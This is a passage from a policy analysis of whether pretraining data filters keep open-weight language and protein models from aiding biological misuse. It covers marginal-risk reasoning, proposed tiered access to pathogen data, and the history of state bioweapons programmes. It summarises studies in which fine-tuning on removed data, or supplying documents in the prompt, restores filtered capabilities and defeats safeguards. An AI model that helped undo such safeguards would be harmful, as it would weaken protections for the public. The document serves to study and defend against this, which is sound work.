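O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the largest gap in their argument, which is that the relationship between the effort of building a hazardous dataset and the effect of fine-tuning on it "is not well understood". They leave this to future work. A dataset that takes ten times as much effort to build might make an attack ten times as effective, or no more effective.

Casper and colleagues are more doubtful. In their March 2026 paper, they call the strength of the data obstacle unclear and question whether developers can build in enough resistance to impose a meaningful barrier to misuse at all. O'Brien and Casper are the first two names on both papers, so what they had put forward as a belief in 2025 had become an open question by 2026. The 2026 paper does cite several studies in which the content of the fine-tuning data made a large difference to how well an attack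 worked. Data quality therefore clearly matters in some settings, though those studies do not show what good data costs.

The evidence so far on filtered biology models comes from two extremes. Wikipedia text restored nothing, and the models substantially resisted even a corpus that matched the test almost perfectly. Real attackers would mostly have something in between, such as a few hundred papers picked by an amateur or a large unsorted collection. Data is a weak obstacle if a badly chosen tenth of the corpus works nearly as well as the whole, but a strong one, at least against people who have no experts, if only a complete corpus chosen by experts makes any difference. Researchers could find out by attacking the same models with progressively worse versions of the harmless corpus. Computing would be a small part of the expense, at roughly $50 to $170 a run.

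## The case that an attacker with the data gains little from the model

Someone who has collected the right papers on a subject, and can tell the good ones from the bad, may not need an AI model at all. If so, developers need not worry much about attackers who have a domain corpus. The argument goes like this:

1. A model's uplift counts only what the model adds to the attacker's best alternative.
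2. To put missing knowledge back into a filtered model, an attacker needs an expert corpus.
3. Anyone who can assemble an expert corpus has the sources, and probably the expertise to judge them.
4. Someone with the sources and the expertise can already do most of what the retrained model would help with.
5. So the retrained model gives that person little uplift.

The first premise is a definition, and the second is fairly safe to assume when the attacker wants the knowledge in the weights. The third and fourth are claims about people and are much easier to doubt. The conclusion is also narrow, because it covers only what the model adds for the person who assembled the corpus. It doesn't cover how dangerous that person is, and an expert with a good corpus may be very dangerous without any AI.

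### The marginal-risk framework

The argument takes a framework that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for open models in general and applies it to training data. The framework, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, has six steps for analysing any kind of misuse. The analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The second and third steps are to describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The fourth is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The last two are to consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and to state the uncertainties and assumptions.

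The second step, describing the existing risk, matters most here. Kapoor and colleagues use the example of open language models that produce accurate information about pandemic-causing pathogens. The same information is on the public internet, so finding it in a model's output does not show that the model has added anything. They also cite two early studies in which a language model did not significantly improve people's access to such information compared with the internet. An expert's own collection of papers should be a better source than a web search, so the same reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to an attacker who has such a collection.

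The framework does not always favour open release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low at the time for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, partly because sophisticated attackers had long used other automated tools. But they judged it considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person.

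NTIA adopted marginal risk partly to avoid restricting open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. Many of the companies and civil-society groups that commented agreed, and GitHub asked that evidence of harmful capabilities account for what people can already find in books and through internet searches. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models but not mandate restrictions on them.

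NTIA also noted that tests on already public models provide a baseline but cannot measure what a future model will add to it. The evidence that would justify restricting a model might therefore become available only after its release.

### Giving the model the documents

An attacker with a corpus can also put a paper in the model's prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The "closed-book" prompt included only the question and the possible answers, while the "open-book" prompt also included the abstract.

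The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Adding circuit breaking after training made them much worse at it, even though the answer was in the prompt. But when the team both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, none of the safeguards worked.

In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this gap in filtering may not matter much. They write that when an attacker can connect a model to a search tool, the model is likely to offer limited uplift, because a person could use the same tool without the model. The footnote is about search tools, but its reasoning applies equally well to a folder of papers.

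The way the team wrote the questions supports the footnote but limits what the test can show. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for questions that experts could answer unaided and that nonexperts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. On questions like these, a person who has the abstract gains almost nothing from the model. But each question involves only a single paragraph and four possible answers, so the test doesn't measure the work that real projects usually require, such as finding the three relevant papers among three hundred, noticing that two of them disagree, and working out which one applies.

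Nobody seems to know how well a model without background in a field would do that kind of work. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than nonexperts at searching the web for answers in their field, and they find it intuitive that the same would apply to language models. To their knowledge, nobody had directly tested this in large models by March 2026. One open problem they list is to compare models that know a field with models that don't, on complex, realistic tasks where both can look things up.

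An attacker who has the documents gains little from fine-tuning if a model that lacks knowledge of the field reads papers as well as a competent one. In that case, a developer also gains little by making fine-tuning harder. If the competent model reads much better, fine-tuning could produce a useful research assistant, though an expert would gain less from it than other people would, because the expert can already read the papers well.

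### Having documents and understanding them

The third premise is that an attacker who has the data also has expertise. This is reasonable for someone who builds a corpus from scratch by reading and judging papers. But people can also get documents by copying a colleague's files, stealing them from a laboratory or paying someone to collect them. Zhang's distinction between money and prior knowledge matters here, because a rich group could own an excellent library that none of its members can understand.

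A model could help such a group a lot by explaining papers at the reader's level, picking out the passages that matter, answering follow-up questions and correcting misunderstandings. A library can't do any of this, and the group's best alternative might be a tutor, who would cost money and might report them. It is less clear how much such explanations would help in a laboratory, because much of the skill is tacit.

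A difficult project may need several kinds of specialist, and an expert who can judge the papers in one field may be a beginner in another. A model trained on the whole corpus may help that expert little on some tasks and a lot on others. It could also save an expert months of reading without changing the chance of eventual success, and a measure based only on success would miss that benefit.

How much expertise we can infer from an attacker having the data also depends on how hard a useful corpus is to assemble. If it has to be a large collection chosen by experts, nearly everyone who builds one will be an expert. But if a novel's worth of reasonable text is enough, as in Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiment, an amateur might be able to assemble it, especially with AI to sort the text.

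This argument is linked to the claim that data is the main obstacle. If good corpora are hard to assemble, few attackers will have one, and most of those few will be people who need the model least, so a developer could feel fairly comfortable releasing a filtered model. But if good corpora are easy to assemble, both arguments fail, because more people can retrain the model and more of them are people it could really help. Citing both arguments therefore gives a developer less assurance than two independent arguments would.

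The person who builds the corpus may also not be the person who uses the model. In Kapoor and colleagues' own example of sexual images, they write that once someone has fine-tuned and shared an image model, nonexperts find it much easier to use than earlier tools such as Photoshop. The people who downloaded the model therefore gained a great deal, even if the person who fine-tuned it was already good at Photoshop and gained little.

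The comparison with biology is imperfect, because an image model produces the harmful thing itself, while a language model produces only text and the reader must still do all the physical work. But the point about uplift still applies, because a novice who downloads a retrained model could not have used the corpus instead.

### One model and four attackers

The figures in this example are invented. A developer releases a filtered model, and an expert retrains it on a corpus. The table shows the chance of success for four attackers with the same harmful aim.

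| Attacker and version of the model | Best alternative | With the model | Uplift in percentage points | Chance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without sources, filtered model as released | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Novice without sources, handed the retrained model | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.8 | 5 |
| Novice with a copied corpus, retrained model | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8 | 3 |
| Expert with the corpus, retrained model | 20% | 22% | 2.0 | 1.1 |

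The first two rows describe the same novice, who gains eight times as much from the retrained model as from the original. Having the documents reduces an attacker's uplift only if the attacker can use them. The novice in the third row has the documents but gains just as much from the retrained model as the novice without them, because the documents alone helped so little.

The expert's chance rises by only a tenth in relative terms, which fits the claim that someone with the data gains little, but the expert gains more percentage points than anyone else in the table. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing such increases in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. By that standard, the fourth premise is too weak. An expert who can already do most of the work may still gain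 a couple of percentage points, which matters if the harm is large enough.

How many people gain matters as well. In the example, two and a half novices with the retrained model add as much expected harm as one expert, assuming that success is equally harmful in each case. (An expert might well attempt something worse.) If an expert retrains the model and publishes it with probability *s*, and *n* novices would then use it, the expected number of extra successes is

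*u*ₑ + *s* × *n* × *u*ₙ,

where *u*ₑ is the expert's uplift and *u*ₙ is each novice's. With a 1 per cent chance of publication and a thousand novices, this comes to

0.02 + 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.008 = 0.10.

Four-fifths of the total comes from people who never had the corpus. If the chance of publication is 0.01 per cent instead, the novices' share falls to 0.0008, and nearly all the added risk comes from the expert.

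### Which alternative to compare with

In the table, the expert's best alternative is to read the corpus unaided, but an expert in late 2026 can also use existing models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines that developers often mix up. A "pre-AI" baseline assumes that the attacker has no modern AI and is limited to, for example, the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the available models that enable the most risk.

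The difference can be large. Suppose the expert could have retrained an older open model on the same corpus and reached 21.5 per cent. The new model's uplift is then half a percentage point instead of two. Both figures are correct. The half point measures what this release would change, and the two points measure the effect of AI, including this release, on what the expert can do.

Developers make the narrower comparison. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus without doing any laboratory work. Reflection ran the trial before releasing its model Beam, to find out whether Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The trial had 20 participants and one significant outlier, and Reflection concluded only that neither model gives novices material uplift.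 If both models had been very helpful, and equally so, the comparison would still have shown no marginal risk.

Tse and colleagues would use this kind of comparison to decide how much scrutiny a model gets. If an open model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, they consider its added risk minimal, and they recommend lighter measures for open models well below the capability of the best closed ones. But they also want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative growth in capabilities calls for a different threshold.

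The invented example shows how small increases can add up. Suppose a developer accepts any release that adds less than one percentage point to the expert's chance, and each new model adds half a point to the last. Every model passes, but after ten of them the expert's chance has risen from 20 to 25 per cent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially, and calls judging each open-weight release against the one before a slippery slope. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still use inconsistent baselines and that total risk could rise undetected.

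Comparisons with rivals add another difficulty. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, though the company promises to stay more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies know enough about each other's models to make such judgements reliably. They also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

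Williams and colleagues argue that, even with perfect information, a company that lowers its safeguards to a rival's level leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers already know about the rival's riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

An expert who can fine-tune models probably meets the first two conditions, since they can easily find and download another open model. A novice may use the best-known model, whether or not it is the most helpful. The post-AI baseline is therefore more convincing for the attacker who has the corpus than for the people who might receive a retrained model. The third condition is a problem for both, because one model might be better at explaining the documents and another at planning the work.

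*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the whole concept as a way of justifying unacceptable risks. Its author reasons that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be no less than about a tenth of the total. A reply disputes this with the case of three developers whose risks are independent and 80 per cent each. If any one of them can cause a catastrophe, the total risk is

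1 − 0.2³ = 99.2 per cent.

Without one of the three developers, the probability of a catastrophe would be 96 per cent, so each developer's marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points. The reply's arithmetic is right, but it also makes the post's complaint look more serious, because each developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk while a catastrophe was almost certain.

Marginal uplift is still a useful measure, because a developer deciding whether to publish one more model needs to know what that model would change. But the developer should also measure total uplift, starting from the risk without any AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) bases its estimate of that starting risk largely on historical rates and case studies. For a filtered open-weight model, a developer could compare an expert who has the corpus and the retrained model with the same expert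 reading unaided, and then with the same expert using the best model already available. If only the second comparison shows little uplift, earlier releases may already provide most of the help.

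## How hard different kinds of biological data are to obtain

Biological data falls into four broad kinds: published literature, public sequence databases, unpublished or restricted records, and skill that nobody has written down. An attacker may be able to download a public database in an afternoon, but may have to steal a laboratory's notebooks to get results it never published. What a safety test shows therefore depends heavily on which kind of data its designers assume the attacker has.

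### From open databases to unwritten skill

Anyone with an internet connection or a university library card can read most of the published literature. Choosing the relevant and reliable papers and turning them into clean training text takes more work. Papers also typically describe the version of an experiment that worked and leave out the failed attempts.

Sequence databases store genes and proteins as strings of letters. The records follow standard formats, so a program can read them in bulk, and collecting them probably takes much less judgement than picking good papers. Much of this openness is deliberate. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began requiring data-sharing plans in 2003 from researchers who sought more than $500,000 in direct costs. In 2007 it extended the requirement to all large studies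 of genetic variation, whatever the amount sought, partly because too many published results could not be reproduced. NIH's restrictions on sharing mainly protect the privacy of human subjects and have little to do with the misuse of data on viruses or bacteria.

Open data is not always ready for training. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a blog post about the National Academies report, notes that well-curated datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

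Companies, hospitals and governments also hold a lot of unpublished data. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, interviewed Steph Guerra, lead author of a report on the subject from the research organisation RAND. Guerra pointed out that drug and biotechnology companies already restrict access to much of their data, and was more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities. An outsider has to steal a company's records, buy them or persuade someone to hand them over, while an insider may need only a login. The National Academies add that private owners are responsible for securing their own data, so how hard it is to obtain presumably varies a lot between companies.

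Tacit knowledge has no file that an attacker could copy. An attacker gets it by practising or by recruiting someone who has it, and even some state weapons programmes had trouble doing this. A language model can learn it from text only after someone with the skill has put it into words, which may be very hard for some of it.

Data can also move from one kind to another. A restricted record becomes public if someone leaks it, and part of a technician's skill becomes a record when a colleague writes it down. These changes are much harder to reverse than to make.

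### What public data did for filtered protein models

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues from AISI, the University of Oxford and several other institutions tested how well a data filter protects a protein model. Protein models learn patterns from protein sequences, much as language models learn patterns from text. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others on data without viral proteins.

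Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely unchanged. The effect grew with model size. On one measure, the filtered model's improvement on viral proteins from the smallest size to the largest was only about 36 per cent of the unfiltered model's, with a wide uncertainty range of 13 to 60 per cent. On other proteins, the figure was 99 per cent. This could encourage developers of large models, since the filter removed most of the benefit of extra size for viral proteins and almost none of it for others.

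The team then trained filtered models on the removed data, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. On one measure, larger models also needed more of the removed data relative to their original training, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford had found with medical text.

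The team concludes that filtering does not hold up against someone with modest computing power "and access to relevant data". Access to data matters at least as much as the price. The $80 excludes the cost of finding and preparing the sequences. The team considers this exclusion reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant data is public, but warns that this "may not hold for other models and data types".

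The formula for attackers who share a corpus, *D* ÷ *n* + *C*, shows why protein models are a special case. Public institutions have already paid *D*, the cost of the data, and *n*, the number of people sharing it, includes everyone with an internet connection. The attacker therefore pays little more than *C*, the cost of computing, which here is at most about $80.

The protein results warrant caution because the team trained each model only once and used a single family of models, which does relatively poorly on viral proteins. The team also measured performance on those proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and no benchmark yet connects the two for models of this type. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the restored models are, though it is good evidence about how well a filter lasts. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations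 on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, gave a similar warning about filtering in a genome model. However, Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, add that the model's predictions are still too modest and unreliable for anyone to weaponize easily.

The assumption that the attacker has the removed data is therefore well founded for a model trained on public sequences. It holds for many people, including many with no laboratory or money, though they may lack the skill to retrain a model or use its output.

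### Language models and practical expertise

The same assumption is much less reliable for a language model if the worry is that people will gain practical expertise from it. The simulated attacker in O'Brien and colleagues' study had a corpus drawn from published papers, but not a laboratory's unpublished records or the skills of its staff.

How much practical skill a model could learn from the literature alone is an open empirical question. If authors leave out different details, a model that reads thousands of papers might piece together what each one omits, and published papers could be enough. But perhaps most authors leave out the same details because every trained reader already knows them, in which case even an excellent library would not contain them.

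Tests of tacit knowledge, such as the one OpenAI used on gpt-oss, cannot fully settle this because written questions can only test skills that someone has put into words. A model that scores well has learned those skills, but a beginner may be held back by the ones nobody has written down.

More computing power will not necessarily make up for missing data. The National Academies contrast biology with chess, where the rules are fully known, so an AI system can improve without new data. Nobody knows the rules of most of the biology in question, so models have to learn from measurements. Someone who lacks the measurements must get them from others or run experiments. Automation could make the experiments easier. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes laboratories where AI systems already run experiments with little or no human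 participation, but an attacker would still need access to one.

An attacker with good training data would still face other obstacles. In 2025, the National Academies judged that retraining a biomedical model for harm takes nontrivial expertise in both machine learning and the relevant biology, and that the attacker would then face significant barriers to building and testing anything. AI has become much better at helping with the machine learning since then, but the barriers to physical work have probably changed less.

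A developer who tests a language model should therefore say which kinds of data its simulated attacker has, such as "published papers, selected by experts", so that outsiders can examine and dispute the assumption. "Relevant data" is too vague because it could mean anything from search engine results to the archive of a weapons laboratory.

### A proposal for five levels of access

If some attackers lack data, governments could try to keep them from getting it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes sorting new pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much the data could add to a model's dangerous capabilities. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

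The lowest level would cover the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. At the next level, researchers would have to use a managed service that logs what they do. Higher levels would require them to prove who they are, then to get approval for each use, and, at the highest level, to pass a screening in advance.

At the top two levels, the proposal relies on secure research environments, where researchers send their code to the data and take away only checked results. Health researchers in England already work this way with patient records, through a service called OpenSAFELY, though not to train large AI models. Under the proposal, a model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside the secure environment, because its weights would contain some of what the model learned from the data.

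Several of the proposed protections are designed for insiders, who would pass an identity check. The data provider could watch for unusual behaviour, such as a large download in the week before someone leaves a job. It could also plant decoy records that no legitimate project would need, or hide markers in a dataset so that investigators can trace a leak to its source. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some of these tools are immature. For example, nobody yet knows how to make a marker survive heavy editing of the data.

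They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would get guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if researchers adequately control the data an attacker would need for fine-tuning, there is less reason to worry about releasing models openly. In effect, they want the law to make data the main obstacle where it is not one already. Maiwald and colleagues support the proposal and find their own results encouraging for it, because their models needed data on a group of viruses to perform well on that group and did not readily learn this from data on other groups. But this support is not fully independent, since Maiwald and Crook co-wrote both papers.

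The proposal may also look more widely endorsed than it is. More than 100 researchers backed data controls in general at a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Iraola Iribarren (2026), in *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*, presents the five levels as part of an open letter from more than 100 researchers. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), the version published in *Science*, describes the proposal as an expansion of that earlier call, which only some of the proposal's authors had joined.

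Others have reached similar conclusions, though. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends a federal office for biological data, access controls based on sensitivity, and more openness from AI developers about the biological data they train on. Guerra, speaking to Owens, called for large new projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access that reserves the most easily misused datasets for legitimate scientists.

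### What the US government has done

In December 2025, Pannu (2025), another author of the five-level proposal, asked Congress to have the White House science office draft a targeted framework for controlling biological data. In July 2026 the White House addressed a related problem by ending federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" takes part. A group from several agencies will monitor developments in AI and biology.

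In November 2026 the White House issued a policy on orders for synthetic DNA. According to the Congressional Research Service, anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, which check both the customer and the sequence. This policy could stop an attacker who has a design and needs the material, but it doesn't limit who can train a model on which data. The Research Service's overview of federal policy that month included no system of access levels for pathogen data.

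One bill in Congress would direct the US standards agency to develop standards that make certain biological datasets ready for AI models. Another, the Web of Biological Data Act, would give American researchers simpler access to high-quality biological data, according to *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026) by the NSCEB, a national commission on biotechnology whose chair introduced the bill. Better-organised data would help vaccine researchers, but anyone else who obtained it would also have less work to do in preparing a corpus.

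### Scientific objections

The National Academies raised the most basic objection, that risky data is hard to define, before Bloomfield and colleagues published their proposal. Researchers struggle to determine which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. They therefore cannot identify in advance a few data points to remove that would block dangerous predictions, such as how to make a virus more virulent, without also blocking useful ones, such as whether a vaccine is safe. The main option is to exclude large amounts of data, which the Academies expect to hinder research.

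This objection is about keeping data out of training altogether. Under a system of access levels, approved researchers could still train on restricted data, so the loss to science should be smaller, but someone would still have to decide which records belong at which level. In the protein experiments, removing data on some groups of viruses mostly affected performance on those groups, so a restriction might do little damage to research on other viruses. This would not solve the Academies' problem when the dangerous and useful predictions concern the same virus.

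Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: their levels assume that a model gains abilities closely related to the data it is trained on. The framework would need revision if models can learn the same abilities from large amounts of more ordinary data, as some existing models already do in part. They call their classification preliminary and ask for experiments that add or remove particular datasets. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, also favours tiered access and considers it unresolved how broad the controls must be to work.

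The other main worry is delay. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, applies it to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus openly on 10 January, and vaccine makers were using such data to choose candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 an expert panel would have had to grant that exception before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

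Existing systems for controlling access to biological data can be slow and restrictive. NIH committees that review requests for human genetic data can take months, and Bloomfield and colleagues report complaints that some of the committees' decisions seem arbitrary. NIH's All of Us programme, which holds health data on American volunteers, lets researchers build models inside its secure system but not take them out. The National Academies doubt that this approach would suit the varied datasets used to train biological AI. A new system with deadlines and appeals might be faster, but it would need funding for staff and for secure computing on the scale that AI training requires.

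### Data that is already public

No access system can take back data that people have already downloaded. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and limit their proposal to newly created data. The sequences that restored the protein models came from public sources, so the proposal would not have prevented that attack.

Controls could still matter more over time. Suppose, as an invented example, that the amount of relevant data doubles every two years and that governments restrict all new data from today. After six years the public would hold

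1 ÷ 2³ = one-eighth

of the total. But the public eighth would be no smaller than it is now. If it is enough to restore a particular filtered model today, it will still be enough for that model in six years. The benefit would come with later models, if they need more data to recover, as the larger protein models did, or if the new data teaches things that the old data cannot.

Even that benefit depends on other countries. Bloomfield and colleagues write that their framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biology laboratories adopts similar rules, because a dataset that one country restricts is still public everywhere if another country publishes it.

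The proposal is also mainly about specialised biological models. Pannu told Axios, for *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), that the concern is not about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The proposed levels cover experimental datasets such as sequences and measurements, and would not change access to the ordinary scientific literature. For a language model filtered to exclude practical biology, an attacker's access to good text would still depend on which papers they can find and judge, and on whether people with the relevant skills have written down what they know.

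## What state bioweapons programmes knew and what they could do

A state weapons programme has at least as much data as the attacker in a generous safety test, and it can hire people who understand that data. If such a programme still struggles, something other than a lack of data must be limiting it. The Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes of the twentieth century all struggled in very different ways, although the Soviet programme also achieved a great deal.

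Much of the debate about state bioweapons programmes concerns *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University. She argues that the main barrier is acquiring and using knowledge, and that governments focus too much on materials and equipment. She and a colleague interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, technicians and managers. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) debated the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, and she replied to their criticisms. She counts a programme as successful only if it produced a weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard, she thinks only the Soviet Union and the United States have succeeded.

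### The Soviet programme

*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the programme from 1928 to at least 1992. Its largest expansion began at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Once the treaty came into force in 1975, the whole programme was illegal and had to stay secret.

The expanded programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. According to one review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the programme employed as many as 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992, which is best read as a rough upper figure. Three ministries shared the work with Biopreparat, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe as only ostensibly civilian. Biopreparat's secret task was to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

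After 1945 the Soviet programme drew on material from the wartime Japanese and American programmes, and it apparently also obtained technical reports that the US Defense Department had carelessly made public. Leitenberg finds that almost every direction of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the earlier American programme. These documents clearly helped the Soviet programme, which had the people to use them.

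According to Leitenberg, by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents along with the means of delivering them, and had factories on standby for a major war. But after nearly two decades of work on genetically engineered strains, its stockpiles still contained only traditional ones. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that by the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting about 20 years earlier.

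In the 1970s the Soviet government founded a virology centre called Vector and staffed it with leading specialists from a nearby university. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ouagrham-Gormley says these specialists needed about five years to learn the weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists from another facility trained them throughout. She thinks it would have taken much longer without that help.

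The other episode comes closer to testing whether documents are enough by themselves. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and passed it to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. Ouagrham-Gormley reports in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the plant received samples and extensive written instructions, but its staff couldn't produce the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took another three years, bringing the total to five.

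Few attackers could get better documents than the Stepnogorsk staff had. The designers had written them for this purpose, and the staff were professionals with a factory. The staff could also ask the designers for help, which someone with a stolen archive could not do.

Ouagrham-Gormley puts much of the blame on how the state ran the programme. The KGB, the Communist Party and the official trade unions had representatives in every facility and interfered in scientific questions. Facilities worked in isolation, so a solution found in one often did not reach the others. Some staff also falsified results. Soviet biology had lost many competent scientists under Stalin, who backed Trofim Lysenko's campaign against genetics. Carus (2014), reviewing Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, writes that at the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union still lacked the scientific skill needed for such weapons.

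Two reviewers in the roundtable, the political scientists Jacques Hymans and Alexander Montgomery, ask how such a badly run programme managed to produce anything. Hymans suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists some protection from Moscow. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous. She credits the successes to the country's earlier research and to a few facility directors and politicians who found ways around the obstacles. Both explanations fit the facts, and we cannot tell from a single programme which is right.

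Dictatorship can't be the whole explanation, because the American programme also had disappointing results. It recruited from universities such as Harvard and MIT, yet its veterans told Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades to know their agents well enough. When President Nixon's government ended the programme in 1969, the programme could do research, production and testing but had no weapon that suited the military. According to Eden and colleagues' summary, Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this to low priority, poor coordination and repeated reorganisation.

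### Iraq and South Africa

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, divided the history of the Iraqi programme into four periods: ambition (1960 to 1985), "near-realization" (1985 to 1991), decline (1991 to 1996), and recovery and transition (1996 to 2003).

According to Hymans, Iraq started with a reasonably strong scientific base, but the regime soon replaced many of its professional scientists with Ba'ath Party loyalists. Ouagrham-Gormley says that nobody on the bioweapons programme's staff, which included a cancer specialist, had expertise that matched the agents the programme had chosen. She describes a similar problem in nuclear work, where Iraq and Libya bought uranium enrichment equipment and left it in its crates because they had nobody who could use it.

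Iraq never had a working weapon by her definition, but the Survey Group's term "near-realization" suggests that it got closer than the word "failure" implies. The decline also began in 1991, the year Iraq lost the Gulf War and United Nations inspectors arrived. Nobody can know what the same staff would have achieved with another five years without interruption, so the outcome does not by itself show that they lacked the knowledge.

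Before the 2003 invasion, US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them. Philip Egert, another reviewer in the roundtable, thinks assessments go wrong in this way when analysts count materials and equipment but ignore whether anyone can use them. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating possession of a dataset as a measure of what its owner can do.

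South Africa's programme had narrower aims. *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981-1995* (Gould, 2006) reports that the apartheid military ran Project Coast from 1981 to 1993. The military wanted irritating and incapacitating agents, covert weapons for assassinating opponents, and protective equipment for its troops in Angola. One man, Wouter Basson, led the work and reported to a military committee. *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002) draws on interviews, documents and evidence from Basson's criminal trial, which ended in his acquittal.

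Ouagrham-Gormley uses this case against the idea that scientists do good work if politicians leave them alone. She writes that Project Coast had complete freedom from political and military authorities, and that Basson used it for personal gain. He also put a dentist with no relevant training in charge of one facility, apparently because the man was loyal to him.

Hymans disputes that the programme failed. Its main task was to develop assassination weapons, and death squads linked to the regime used them extensively. He argues that the government would have organised the work differently if it had wanted something more ambitious. A programme with small aims can therefore achieve them with much less expertise than Vector or Stepnogorsk needed.

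### What the documents left out

Ouagrham-Gormley attributes many of these difficulties to tacit knowledge, which she divides into several kinds. Personal knowledge comes from years of practice, and people may not notice they have it. Communal knowledge belongs to a team that has worked together for a long time. No single member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. There is also unwritten knowledge in an organisation's habits and the way it divides up work.

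Her best example comes from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire quality so high that Western colleagues suspected them of making the numbers up. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a Russian scientist visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts that he greased the thread with oil from his own skin. They had been using animal grease, and they needed about a year of practice to match his results.

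The British physicists lacked a fact that can be written in one sentence, the practice that makes it useful, and the confidence that the result was possible. A document could have supplied the fact. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the confidence matters a great deal, because people who have seen an experiment succeed will keep trying after many failures.

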